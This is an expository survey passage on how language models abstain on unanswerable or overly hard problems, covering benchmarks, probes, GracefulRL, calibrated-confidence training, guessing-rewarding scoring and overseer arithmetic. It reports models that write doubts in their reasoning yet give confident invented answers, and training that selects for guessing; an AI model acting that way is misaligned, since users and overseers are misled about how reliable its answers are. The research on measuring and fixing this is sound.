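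Most abstention benchmarks use unanswerable questions because designers can label each question once and use the label for every model. When a question is answerable but hard, the right label depends on the model's ability. For example, the seed-46 network should decline most 80-digit strings, but the seed-47 network should answer them. Abstaining correctly on hard problems therefore mostly requires a model to recognize the limits of its own ability, which unanswerable questions don't directly test.

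### Questions without an answer

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that together contain over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some of these questions lack a necessary detail or rest on a false premise. Others ask for an opinion, for something nobody knows, or for a fact that may have changed since the model's training. For mathematics and science, the researchers took problems from existing benchmarks such as GSM8K and deleted the information before the final question.

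Their main measure is *recall*, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. A model that always abstains has a recall of 100%, so they also checked how often models abstained on answerable questions and found that this was generally rare. A small language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and it was right on 88% of a hand-labelled sample.

Most models did well on questions whose answers nobody knows but struggled with the other kinds. Size made almost no difference, even between the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

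Training for reasoning made abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they were built from and found that abstention dropped by 24% on average. It fell even in mathematics and science, where the reasoning models had become more accurate. These models often wrote doubts in their reasoning that they left out of the final answer. Letting one of them reason longer raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or fell.

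Two pairs of models are weak evidence for a general claim, but Kirichenko and colleagues also found that abstention got worse during the training of a single model, Tülu 3. They tested versions saved after each training stage, and the decline came in the last stage, which used reinforcement learning with rewards for verifiably correct answers. A system prompt describing when to abstain improved abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models.

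### Models that answer despite signs of a flaw

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, found evidence that a model can answer an unanswerable question even though something in its computation distinguishes that question from an ordinary one. They gave five open-weight reasoning models competition problems that had become unsolvable, for instance because a key number was missing. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information.

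The models often invented the missing detail and gave an answer. In other cases, they kept returning to the flaw and hit the 10,000-token limit before reaching a conclusion. When the researchers interrupted these unfinished attempts and asked for an answer, the models correctly abstained in more than half of them.

The researchers also trained probes on the models' activations to tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones. The probes' accuracy rose as the reasoning progressed, and most were right more than 80% of the time by the end. In another test, the models could often explain why a problem was unsolvable, but this is weaker evidence because the request revealed that the problem was flawed.

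Liu and colleagues then used such internal signals to decide when to steer a model towards abstaining.

| Model | Abstained on unsolvable problems: before, after | Correct on solvable problems: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17%, 61% | 62%, 61% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21%, 74% | 70%, 67% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37%, 74% | 70%, 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47%, 75% | 61%, 62% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54%, 78% | 67%, 65% |

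Much of the failure therefore came from models detecting the signal but not acting on it. This may not be true of problems beyond a model's ability, because a solvable problem that is too hard for the model may contain no flaw that a reader could find in the text, such as a missing number.

### Reasoning models, instruction-tuned models and people

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, September 2026) compared models from six families with people, using questions from AbstentionBench and QuestBench. QuestBench includes school arithmetic problems with one quantity removed.

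All the reasoning models were worse at abstaining than at answering, and all abstained less reliably than people did. Instruction-tuned models were better at abstaining than at answering in four of the six families. Reasoning training can widen the gap between the two skills just by improving the answers, so the gap measures lost abstention less directly than the drop in recall on AbstentionBench does.

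The human results came from 83 people, who each answered six questions from a pool of 24. They saw examples of answerable and unanswerable questions, then chose between "answerable" and "not definitively answerable" for each question. The models' prompt warned that information might be missing, but they had to abstain in free text, so the comparison somewhat favours the people. Even so, people were less accurate at spotting unanswerable mathematics questions than answerable ones.

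People spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. The models reasoned for at least as long on the unanswerable ones, even though they first mentioned the missing information within roughly the first quarter of their reasoning. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore designed a training reward that penalizes continuing after that point:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the response is right, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (*n* − *k*)/*n*

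Here *n* is the number of sentences in the reasoning and *k* is the position of the first sentence that identifies missing information. Suppose a model identifies the gap in sentence 10 and correctly abstains. If it stops after 12 sentences, its reward is about 0.92, but if it continues to 40, its reward is 0.625.

Training four small models this way shortened their reasoning by 44% on average and lowered their accuracy on answerable questions by about 3 percentage points. The paper's summary reports an average improvement in abstention of 14.7%, while its results section reports a 17.5-point rise in recall. Rewarding only correct responses, and counting abstention as correct on unanswerable questions, also improved recall. The training and test questions came from the same two benchmarks. The reward can help only where there is missing information to find.

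### Scoring that rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame much of the failure to abstain on how developers score models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing scores higher even at *p* = 1%.

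Now suppose a wrong answer costs λ points. The expected score from guessing is

*p* − λ(1 − *p*)

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than λ/(1 + λ). A penalty of 1 point makes guessing worthwhile above 50%, and a penalty of 9 points makes it worthwhile only above 90%. This is Chow's rule on a different scale, with α = 1/(1 + λ).

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. One abstains on those 40, while the other guesses and gets 8 right and 32 wrong.

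| Penalty for a wrong answer | Score of the model that abstains | Score of the model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 68 |
| 0.25 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 60 | 36 |

When wrong answers carry no penalty, a model that guesses appears better than one that abstains, even if both know the same things. A developer who picks or trains models by that score will select for guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SWE-bench, MATH and Humanity's Last Exam among the benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding a few specialized tests for invented facts won't be enough while the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

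The scoring argument fits the decline in Tülu 3's last training stage, but Kalai and colleagues also show that some errors should arise before a model receives any such reward. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a model trained just to reproduce the text's distribution to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The birthday argument concerns arbitrary facts with no pattern to learn, whereas the scoring argument also applies to mathematics and software.

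A penalty gives the model a reason to abstain, but the model still needs a good estimate of *p*. Training must also find the policy with the highest reward, and Terven and colleagues got no consistent gains from reinforcement learning with a reward for abstaining.

### Training a model to fall back

In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) identify one reason such training can fail. Their method, GracefulRL, assigns a value of 1 to success, 0 to an error and *c* to a safe fallback, with *c* between 0 and 1. The fallback might be saying "I don't know", undoing changes to a database or handing the task to another model. An attempt that succeeds with probability *s* is worth making when *s* is above *c*. A value of *c* = 0.8 corresponds to α = 0.2 in Chow's rule.

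#### Why ordinary training can collapse

In *policy gradient* training, a model makes several attempts at each task, and training makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose a model initially succeeds in 20% of its attempts, a success is worth 1, and the fallback is worth 0.4. Falling back then earns twice as much on average as trying, so training shifts the model towards falling back before it has learned to solve the tasks.

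Once the model almost always falls back, the training signal nearly disappears. Suppose it now falls back 98% of the time, succeeds 1% of the time and makes an error 1% of the time. Its attempts succeed half the time, so always trying would earn 0.5 on average instead of about 0.4. In a simple model with one adjustable number for each outcome, the push towards an outcome is

probability of the outcome × (its reward − average reward)

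For success, this is 0.01 × (1 − 0.402), or about 0.006. The model would benefit from trying more often, but it tries too rarely for training to reinforce success.

Arora and colleagues demonstrated this with a small network in a maze. The network could try to reach a goal within 50 steps or walk to a safe square that was easy to reach. With *c* = 0.1, a network trained with either of two standard methods would be expected to rarely use the safe square, and with one method it did stop using it. With that same method at 0.2, close to the network's initial success rate, it still reached the goal sometimes but soon stopped improving. At every tested value from 0.3 up, it always went to the safe square. Rewarding more varied actions, a common remedy, did not help.

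#### The logarithmic objective

GracefulRL instead maximizes

(1 − *c*) log(probability of success) + *c* log(1 − probability of error)

As success becomes rare, the logarithm of its probability falls steeply, which cancels the small probability that weakened the signal. In the example with 98% fallbacks, the push towards success is now about 0.59, roughly a hundred times as large as before. The other term penalizes errors and matters more as *c* rises.

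In practice, the training program estimates this push from a limited number of attempts. In the simplest version, a single success among 32 attempts gets as much weight as 16 successes would get combined. But if all 32 attempts end in the fallback, there is nothing to learn from. In the maze at *c* = 0.8, GracefulRL collapsed to the fallback with 16 or 32 attempts per update, but kept some successes with 64.

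The logarithm also changes which policy is best. Suppose every attempt at a problem has the same chance *s* of success, and *s* is below *c*. To maximize the average reward, the model should never try. To maximize the logarithmic objective, it should try with probability (1 − *c*)/(1 − *s*), which follows from setting the derivative to zero. At *c* = 0.8 and *s* = 0.1, it would try 22% of the time and give a wrong answer in 20% of all cases. These attempts give the model something to learn from, but it will answer more often than a user who takes *c* literally would want.

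#### Competition mathematics

Arora and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models on mathematics problems with known answers, using five values of *c* at once. They added a sentence to each problem to set the level of caution, telling the model always to attempt an answer at *c* = 0 and to avoid guessing at *c* = 0.8.

On problems from the 2024 to 2026 AIME competitions, raising *c* from 0 to 0.8 cut the 4-billion-parameter model's error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while its success rate fell by 3.1 percentage points. If the model answered every problem at *c* = 0, as instructed, its success rate fell from 20.9% to 17.8%.

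| | *c* = 0 | *c* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20.9% | 17.8% |
| Wrong | 79.1% | 8.9% |
| Abstained | 0% | 73.3% |
| Accuracy among the answers given | 20.9% | 66.7% |

The cautious model answers about 27% of the problems and gets two thirds of those answers right. If it abstained on some problems even at *c* = 0, its coverage and accuracy at *c* = 0.8 would both be slightly lower.

This is a large improvement, but an accuracy of 67% is below the 80% needed to make answering worthwhile at *c* = 0.8. With rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0.8 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer, the cautious model averages a reward of about 0.76 per problem, compared with 0.8 for always abstaining. The logarithmic objective may explain part of this shortfall, since it favours some attempts below the threshold, and AIME may also be harder than the training problems. For a user who values an abstention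 at 0.6, the same responses average about 0.62, slightly more than always abstaining.

An abstention can be useful even when the model's explanation for it is wrong. In one case at *c* = 0.4, a trained model had to count the ways to divide a 10-by-10 grid into five rectangular loops. The model assumed every loop contains 20 cells, although five nested loops of 36, 28, 20, 12 and 4 cells also fill the grid. It didn't notice this mistake and abstained because the counting seemed too complex.

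Ordinary policy gradient training at *c* = 0.4 made the smaller model abstain on every training problem. With GracefulRL, the success rate on those problems was 21% and the abstention rate was 58%. The researchers also tried keeping the reward for abstaining below the model's current success rate. The larger model then abstained on about 30% of problems for a while, but later almost stopped abstaining and got about 57% wrong.

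They also tested the larger model on AbstentionBench without training it on those questions. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.472 at *c* = 0.2 to 0.677 at *c* = 0.8, compared with 0.590 for an instruction-tuned Qwen3 model of the same size. So caution learned on answerable mathematics problems carried over to questions with no definite answer, including some outside mathematics. It is still unknown whether the model would also decline the right problems when the mathematics is much harder.

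#### Minesweeper

Arora and colleagues also trained a model to play Minesweeper, where revealing a mine ends the game. Revealing every safe cell counts as a success, and surviving to the last turn without finishing counts as a fallback. They trained it on puzzles that take 8 steps to solve and tested it on 500 new puzzles with a budget of 12 steps.

| Training | Solved | Hit a mine | Survived without finishing |
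|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for falling back | 67.4% | 17.0% | 15.6% |
| GracefulRL, *c* = 0.25 | 66.0% | 13.4% | 20.6% |
| GracefulRL, *c* = 0.5 | 77.4% | 6.0% | 16.6% |
| GracefulRL, *c* = 0.75 | 73.6% | 5.6% | 20.8% |
| Ordinary policy gradient, *c* = 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At *c* = 0.5, the model solved more puzzles and hit fewer mines than the model without a fallback reward. Arora and colleagues suggest that learning to play safely leads to positions from which the puzzle is easier to finish. The model without a fallback reward hit far more mines late in the game, when an unfinished puzzle was worth nothing and a risky move could still win.

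This is one of the few tests that used longer problems after training than during it. It shows that caution learned on 8-step problems can carry over to 12-step ones, but the rules stayed the same and the increase in length was modest. The researchers did not test coding agents or other long tasks.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

A developer can instead train a model to state its confidence and apply a threshold afterwards. Damani and colleagues introduced RLCR for this purpose in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). The model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and the reward is

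*r* − (*q* − *r*)²

where *r* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the best report is *q* = *p*, which gives an expected reward of *p*². The model therefore has a reason both to be accurate and to report its chances honestly.

A logarithmic penalty on the stated confidence also makes the true probability the best report, but it can reward a deliberately wrong answer more than a real attempt. If the model has a 30% chance of solving a problem and reports that confidence, its expected reward is 0.09 with the Brier score and about −0.31 with the logarithmic penalty. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0 under both. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the Brier score removes the incentive to give such answers because its penalty is bounded.

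Damani and colleagues confirmed this on an artificial prediction task. The model trained with the Brier score reached 34.4% accuracy. The model trained with the logarithmic penalty was never right but almost perfectly calibrated, because it gave an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time.

Arora and colleagues compared GracefulRL with RLCR on mathematics, making the RLCR model abstain when its confidence fell below various thresholds. At both model sizes, GracefulRL gave more correct answers with the same number of errors or fewer. During RLCR training, the larger model's accuracy on AIME peaked around step 400 and then fell while its Brier score kept improving. The smaller model used only three confidence values, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, which left few thresholds to choose from.

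The comparison mixes two differences, because RLCR used ordinary policy gradients and GracefulRL used its own objective. Arora and colleagues suggest that RLCR might keep more of its accuracy with an objective like theirs. RLCR also lets a user choose any threshold after training and see how confident the model is in each answer. But the threshold is only as reliable as the confidence, and the RLCR model tested on MinervaMath was overconfident. A single confidence value is also a poor fit for Minesweeper, where the player must decide at every step whether to continue.

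### Frontier models

The clearest figures for frontier models come from tests of factual knowledge. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes a benchmark of difficult questions with definite answers, which tests whether models abstain when they don't know the answer. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs it, gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, so guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

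The company also reports a *hallucination rate*, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. Selective risk instead divides wrong answers by all answers given. A model with 90 correct answers, 9 wrong ones and 1 abstention has a hallucination rate of 90% but a selective risk of about 9%.

In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score is 46. If partial answers count as 0 in the net score, these figures imply the following approximate results.

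| | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Wrong among full answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% |

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Carbon, but it also gives wrong answers to about two thirds of the rest. Which model scores higher depends on the penalty for a wrong answer, as in the scoring argument of Kalai and colleagues. Fable 5.1 scores higher when there is no penalty, and Carbon scores higher once the penalty exceeds about half a point.

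Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Its net score is not among the top three, so it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly. A model can also get a low rate by declining nearly every question. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

Rates differ widely between developers' models. On the earlier version of the benchmark, they were 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 86% for GPT-5.5, according to the newsletter karozieminski. These figures are not directly comparable with the October results, because the new version dropped questions that had become too easy.

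Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, as summarized in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, reports results on 100Q-Hard, an internal set of difficult factual questions. The model answered 60.1% correctly, was unsure on 12.9%, and got the remaining 27% wrong, so about 31% of the answers it gave were wrong. It knew much more than Claude Opus 4.6, which answered 41% correctly, but it still guessed often.

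These results may not carry over to hard mathematics or software. On a factual question, the model mainly has to detect whether it has learned the answer, while on a long problem it may have to detect a failed step in its reasoning. Similarly, the probes that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained on trivia did not carry over to the math problems in GSM8K.

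## How many correct answers does abstaining give up?

A model that declines every unfamiliar problem withholds the correct answers it would have given along with the wrong ones. The share of declined inputs on which it loses a correct answer is the accuracy it would have had on them. If it declines 40% of its inputs and would have been right on half of those, it gives up correct answers to 20% of all inputs.

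This loss can be large or small for the same kind of shift. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* reports that an image classifier was right on 93.7% of the original CIFAR-10 photographs, 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, and 37.9% at a factor of 4. If a system detected and declined every brightened image, then for every 1,000 images at factor 2 it would prevent 196 errors but discard 804 correct answers, about four for each error. At factor 4, it would prevent 621 errors and discard 379 correct answers.

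Under Chow's rule with a penalty of α = 0.4 per abstention, abstaining on 1,000 images gives a total penalty of 400. Answering them all gives a penalty of 196 at factor 2 and 621 at factor 4, so abstaining reduces the penalty only at factor 4. Better detection would not help, because the detector is already perfect in both cases.

### Estimating the loss

A developer who can see the withheld answers can check them against correct labels and count how many were right. A paying customer usually can't see those answers. In *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023) worked out when an outsider can still estimate the *counterfactual score*, or how well the model would have done if it had answered everything.

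This score cannot be calculated from coverage and selective risk alone. In one simulation, a classifier answered 55% of inputs and was right on 86% of those. It would also have been right on 86% of all inputs, so abstaining gave up correct answers to 39% of all inputs without making the remaining answers more accurate. Another classifier answered 62% of inputs with 81% accuracy, but would have been right on only 74% if it had answered all of them. It would therefore have been right on about 63% of the inputs it declined.

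Estimating the score requires every input to have some chance of being answered. If a model always declines a certain kind of input, its hidden answers could be all correct or all wrong, and the customer's data would look the same. If it instead answers a random 5% of the inputs it would normally decline, each of those answers can represent 20 such inputs. Suppose it answers 50 out of 1,000 and gets 30 right. It would then have gotten roughly 600 of the 1,000 right, give or take about 140.

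Choe and colleagues combine this weighting with a second model that predicts the score from the input. In their simulation, this halved the width of the confidence intervals. They suggest that safety-critical uses may need a policy requiring occasional answers of this kind. But someone must still mark the answers, which may be impossible for hard problems. Most of the evidence therefore comes from leaving hard problems with known answers out of the training data.

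### Training on easy problems

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested language models on hard questions after giving them easy examples, hard examples or none. They then calculated the share of the possible improvement that easy examples provided:

(accuracy with easy examples − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with hard examples − accuracy with none)

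For example, if accuracy is 50% with no examples, 60% with hard ones and 58% with easy ones, the easy examples recover 80% of the gap.

The main experiments used Llama-2-70b, an open-weight model from 2023, and four sets of questions on science, mathematics and general knowledge. The researchers gave the model up to ten examples in the prompt, or trained it on 160. They sorted the questions by six human measures of difficulty, including school grade and the number of reasoning steps. Easy examples in the prompt recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap. The benefit seemed to shrink when the examples were much easier than the test questions. On college science and mathematics questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples recovered 57%.

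The share can be high even when the model gets most of the hard questions wrong. If accuracy is 20% with no examples and 30% with either easy or hard examples, easy examples recover the whole gap, but the model still gets 70% of the questions wrong. The formula compares the gains from easy and hard examples, but the number of correct answers given up by abstaining depends on the model's accuracy.

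In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) reported accuracy on MATH, which has five levels of difficulty. They trained models on levels 1 to 3 and tested them on all five. Some were *solvers*, which write solutions, and others were *evaluators*, which judge whether a solution or its steps are correct. The table gives results for solvers based on Llemma, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters.

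| Training | Correct on levels 1–3 | Correct on levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions from all levels | 51.7% | 13.7% |
| Solutions from levels 1–3 only | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning guided by an evaluator trained on levels 1–3 | 53.8% | 16.0% |

Leaving out the hard solutions made almost no difference on the hard problems, where the gap of 1.2 percentage points is about three problems. But accuracy was low either way. If the solver trained on easy solutions had declined levels 4 and 5, it would have given up a correct answer on about one problem in seven and avoided an error on the rest.

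Sun and colleagues found that evaluators carried over to hard problems better than solvers did. They sampled many solutions to each problem and weighted each solution's vote by its score from an evaluator trained on easy problems. This beat a plain majority vote, especially on hard problems. In programming, a 34-billion-parameter model trained on introductory problems solved 6% of interview-level problems with its single most likely program, and 10.7% when an evaluator chose from 16 programs. An evaluator that can rank solutions might also detect when none is good enough, but the experiments did not include abstention.

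The accuracies are out of date. GPT-OSS-20B got 92% of MATH problems right in tests by Lugoloobi and colleagues, so abstaining on the two hardest levels would now mostly discard correct answers.

### Difficulty measured by models

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* grades questions by how many language models get them right, instead of by human judgement. The researchers collected the results of more than 4,000 models on each of six question sets. They then fitted a *Rasch model*, a tool from educational testing that gives each question a difficulty β and each language model an ability θ. The probability of a correct answer is

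1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A model whose ability equals a problem's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 73% if its ability is one unit above the difficulty and 12% if it is two units below.

The researchers divided each set into ten groups of increasing difficulty. They fine-tuned a model on one group and measured how its accuracy changed on the other nine. They did this with seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. The gains were largest on groups close in difficulty to the training group. On MMLU-Pro, training on the easiest group helped with neighbouring groups, but the benefit faded quickly in the harder half. When the difference in difficulty was large, accuracy sometimes fell below its starting level.

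These results probably differ from those of Hase and colleagues for several reasons. One is that people and models find different questions hard. For example, one third-grade question asks what happens to a rolling ball pushed in the direction it is already moving. It is in the hardest group, and two models with at least 70 billion parameters got it wrong. Most human measures of difficulty correlated little with the models' results. Many questions that people call hard are therefore easy for a model, which makes the gap between easy and hard questions look smaller than it is. Using two or three difficulty levels instead of ten has a similar effect, because it averages large and small gaps together.

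The studies also started from different models. Hase and colleagues mainly used a model without instruction tuning, which probably had more to gain from a few examples than the instruction-tuned models in the later study. Fine-tuning can make models worse for reasons unrelated to difficulty. When the researchers trained on the official MATH solutions, every model got worse, so they switched to correct solutions written by models.

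A gain of zero on the hardest group means that training on easy questions did not improve the model's performance there. The model may still answer many of those questions correctly, and abstaining would give up those answers.

### Results from 2026

The amount of training data may explain more of the disagreement. In *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two mathematics models on 1,000 to 128,000 problems from seven ranges of difficulty, with difficulty measured by the length of the worked solution. For a given amount of data, problems of intermediate difficulty worked best, and the best difficulty rose with the amount of data. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, a training group had about 1,200 questions for MMLU-Pro and about 120 for the science questions of ARC.

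Liu and colleagues also used artificial arithmetic problems, where they could set the exact number of operations. Training on easy problems improved the model on easy ones but made it worse on harder ones. Training on a small number of very hard problems made it worse at every level. They relate this to a bound on the average loss on test problems, which adds three terms:

- the loss on the training examples
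- a term that shrinks with more examples and grows with how far training moves the model from its starting point
- *C* times the total variation distance between training and test problems, where *C* is the largest possible loss

Harder training problems tend to increase the bound's middle term and reduce its last term. The bound helps explain the trade-off, but like other bounds that use this distance, it gives no guarantee when the supports are disjoint.

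The training method matters too. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* used only supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to reproduce given answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* found that this was the only method that failed to improve performance on hard instances after training on easy ones. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on MATH levels 1 to 3 got 29.0% of level 4 problems right, compared with 24.9% after training on all five levels. Training on a random subset the same size as levels 1 to 3 did even worse, so shorter training does not explain the higher score.

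However, *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) found that training only on very easy or only on very hard problems generally gave worse results than training on a mix. It studied a method in which a model answers problems and learns from a teacher model's feedback on those answers.

Problems can also be unfamiliar in form. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* reports almost no benefit, and sometimes harm, when the test used the same procedure in a different representation. A rule that abstains on anything unfamiliar would treat a new form and greater difficulty alike, although the model's chances of success may be very different in the two cases.

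### The support of a pretrained model

In the remainder task, it is clear what P is because the networks trained only on strings of up to 40 digits. However, a language model fine-tuned on easy problems has already trained on much of the internet. A college physics problem may be outside the support of the fine-tuning data but common in the pretraining data, perhaps appearing word for word with its solution.

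Whether a problem is off-support depends on which training data we count. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) calls all difficulties above the trained range out-of-distribution, but it counts only the fine-tuning data. The impossibility argument with rules A and B has to count all the training data, including pretraining, because one correctly answered 80-digit string in the pretraining text would rule out B even if the fine-tuning examples could not.

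Hase and colleagues similarly explain their results by saying they think easy examples draw out knowledge and skills the model acquired in pretraining. They don't claim that the examples teach new ones. They also could not check whether the test questions were in the pretraining data, so the models may have memorized some answers. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* has the same limitation, and both papers recommend testing on questions collected after pretraining ended.

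Memorized answers inflate estimates of how many correct answers a model gives up by abstaining. Suppose a model gets 60% of a benchmark's hard questions right, but a third of those questions were in its pretraining data and it gets all of them right. Its accuracy on the rest is only 40%. A developer who relied on the 60% figure would overestimate by half how many correct answers the model gives up when it declines new problems.

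A detector fitted to the fine-tuning data can make the opposite mistake and flag problems that pretraining covered well. Access to all the training data would help, but it would not settle which problems are familiar. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* cites a finding that new images almost never lie in the *convex hull* of the training images, which is the set of all their weighted averages. By that standard, even ordinary test images drawn from P require extrapolation.

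### Choosing which problems to decline

Kamath and colleagues compared abstaining on unfamiliar questions with abstaining on likely errors. They trained a second model on the same questions and features as their calibrator, but to predict whether a question came from an unfamiliar dataset rather than whether BERT would answer it correctly. At 80% accuracy, BERT could answer 37.9% of questions when it declined the most unfamiliar ones, compared with 56.1% when it used the calibrator. At 90% accuracy, it could answer 14.3% and 29.4%. Even the top softmax probability worked better than the unfamiliarity score, which didn't identify the unfamiliar questions that BERT would get right.

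A model that abstains only on unfamiliar inputs still answers some familiar ones incorrectly. At normal brightness, the CIFAR-10 classifier misclassifies 63 of every 1,000 images, and a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would accept all 63.

But an imperfect predictor of errors is not always the better choice. Suppose the predictor flags 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. The table shows the total penalty per 1,000 brightened images when each error adds 1 and each abstention adds α.

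| Policy | Factor 2, α = 0.4 | Factor 2, α = 0.1 | Factor 4, α = 0.4 | Factor 4, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 196 | 196 | 621 | 621 |
| Decline everything | 400 | 100 | 400 | 100 |
| Decline predicted errors | 157 | 98 | 412 | 289 |

At factor 2, where the classifier is mostly right, declining only the predicted errors gives the lowest penalty for both values of α, but only barely at α = 0.1. At factor 4, the predictor misses 248 errors, so declining everything gives a slightly lower penalty at α = 0.4 and a far lower one at α = 0.1. The comparison also depends on the predictor working as well at factor 4 as at factor 2, but predictors of failure have to extrapolate too, so they may do worse on much harder problems.

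A developer can test the predictor on the hardest problems that people can still mark, after training it only on easier ones. If it works there, it is reasonable to use it on slightly harder problems and keep many of the correct answers. For problems far beyond any that people can mark, the test is much weaker evidence. If errors would be serious, it is safer to decline these problems, even though nobody can measure how many correct answers this gives up. The model could give up fewer by abstaining only where rules that fit the training data disagree, but this requires a suitable class of rules.

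## What does an overseer gain when a model abstains?

An overseer is the person or system that decides which of a model's answers to rely on. When a model abstains well, fewer of its remaining answers are wrong, and the overseer knows which problems need attention. But someone still has to handle the declined problems, and the overseer's gain depends largely on how well they can do that.

### The arithmetic for 1,000 problems

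Suppose a model receives 800 problems within its training range and 200 beyond it. If it answered them all, it would get 95% of the first group right and 20% of the second. A detector flags 80% of the problems beyond the range, but also 10% of those within it, and the model abstains on every flagged problem.

| | Within range | Beyond range | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
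| Wrong if the model answers everything | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Declined | 80 | 160 | 240 |
| Correct answers lost | 76 | 32 | 108 |
| Answered | 720 | 40 | 760 |
| Wrong among those answered | 36 | 32 | 68 |

When the model abstains on the 240 flagged problems, the error rate among its answers falls from 20% to 8.9%. The flags also show the overseer where errors are more common. If the model answered every problem, about 48 of 240 randomly chosen answers would be wrong, compared with 132 of the answers to the 240 flagged problems.

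These figures assume that, within each group, the detector is equally likely to flag problems the model would get right and problems it would get wrong. Without that assumption, the same flag rates could leave anywhere from 0 to 80 errors. No errors would remain if the detector flagged all 200 problems that the model gets wrong, and 80 would remain if it missed all 40 errors within the training range and the model failed on all 40 of the hard problems that got through.

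The next table shows the error rate among the answers the model gives, for different shares of hard problems and different detector catch rates. The other numbers stay fixed.

| Share of problems beyond the range | No abstention | Detector catches 50% | Catches 80% | Catches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.8% | 7.1% | 5.9% | 5.2% |
| 20% | 20% | 14.1% | 8.9% | 6.0% |
| 50% | 42.5% | 31.8% | 18.6% | 8.9% |

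When hard problems are rare, even a good detector lowers the error rate only a little, and most of the problems it flags are familiar. If 5% of 1,000 problems are hard and the detector catches 80% of those, the model declines 135 problems, 95 of which are within its training range. When half the problems are hard, the same detector leaves an error rate of almost 19% on the problems the model answers. Catching every hard problem would still leave an error rate of 5%, which is the model's error rate on familiar problems.

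The overseer can measure the 10% false alarm rate on easy problems, but usually knows neither the share of hard problems nor the catch rate. Suppose the detector flags 240 of 1,000 problems. There could be 200 hard problems with a catch rate of 80%, or 350 with a catch rate of 50%. In the second case, about 169 of the 760 answers are wrong, which is 22%, compared with 8.9% in the first case. The overseer can't distinguish the two cases from the number of abstentions. Marking a random sample of 100 answers would probably distinguish them, but the extra errors are all on hard problems, which the overseer may be unable to mark.

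### Learning to defer

Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty α to each abstention. In practice, a declined problem often goes to a doctor, a moderator or another model, and this receiver may also get it wrong. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed *learning to defer*, which trains a model to account for the receiver's strengths and weaknesses. They showed that ordinary abstention is the special case in which the receiver's expected loss is the same on every problem.

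One example is a model that detects melanoma but is bad at recognizing a type without pigment. Ordinary abstention would send those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognizing this type, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. If the doctor is very good at diagnosing some other illness, the model should defer to the doctor on that illness even when it is fairly confident.

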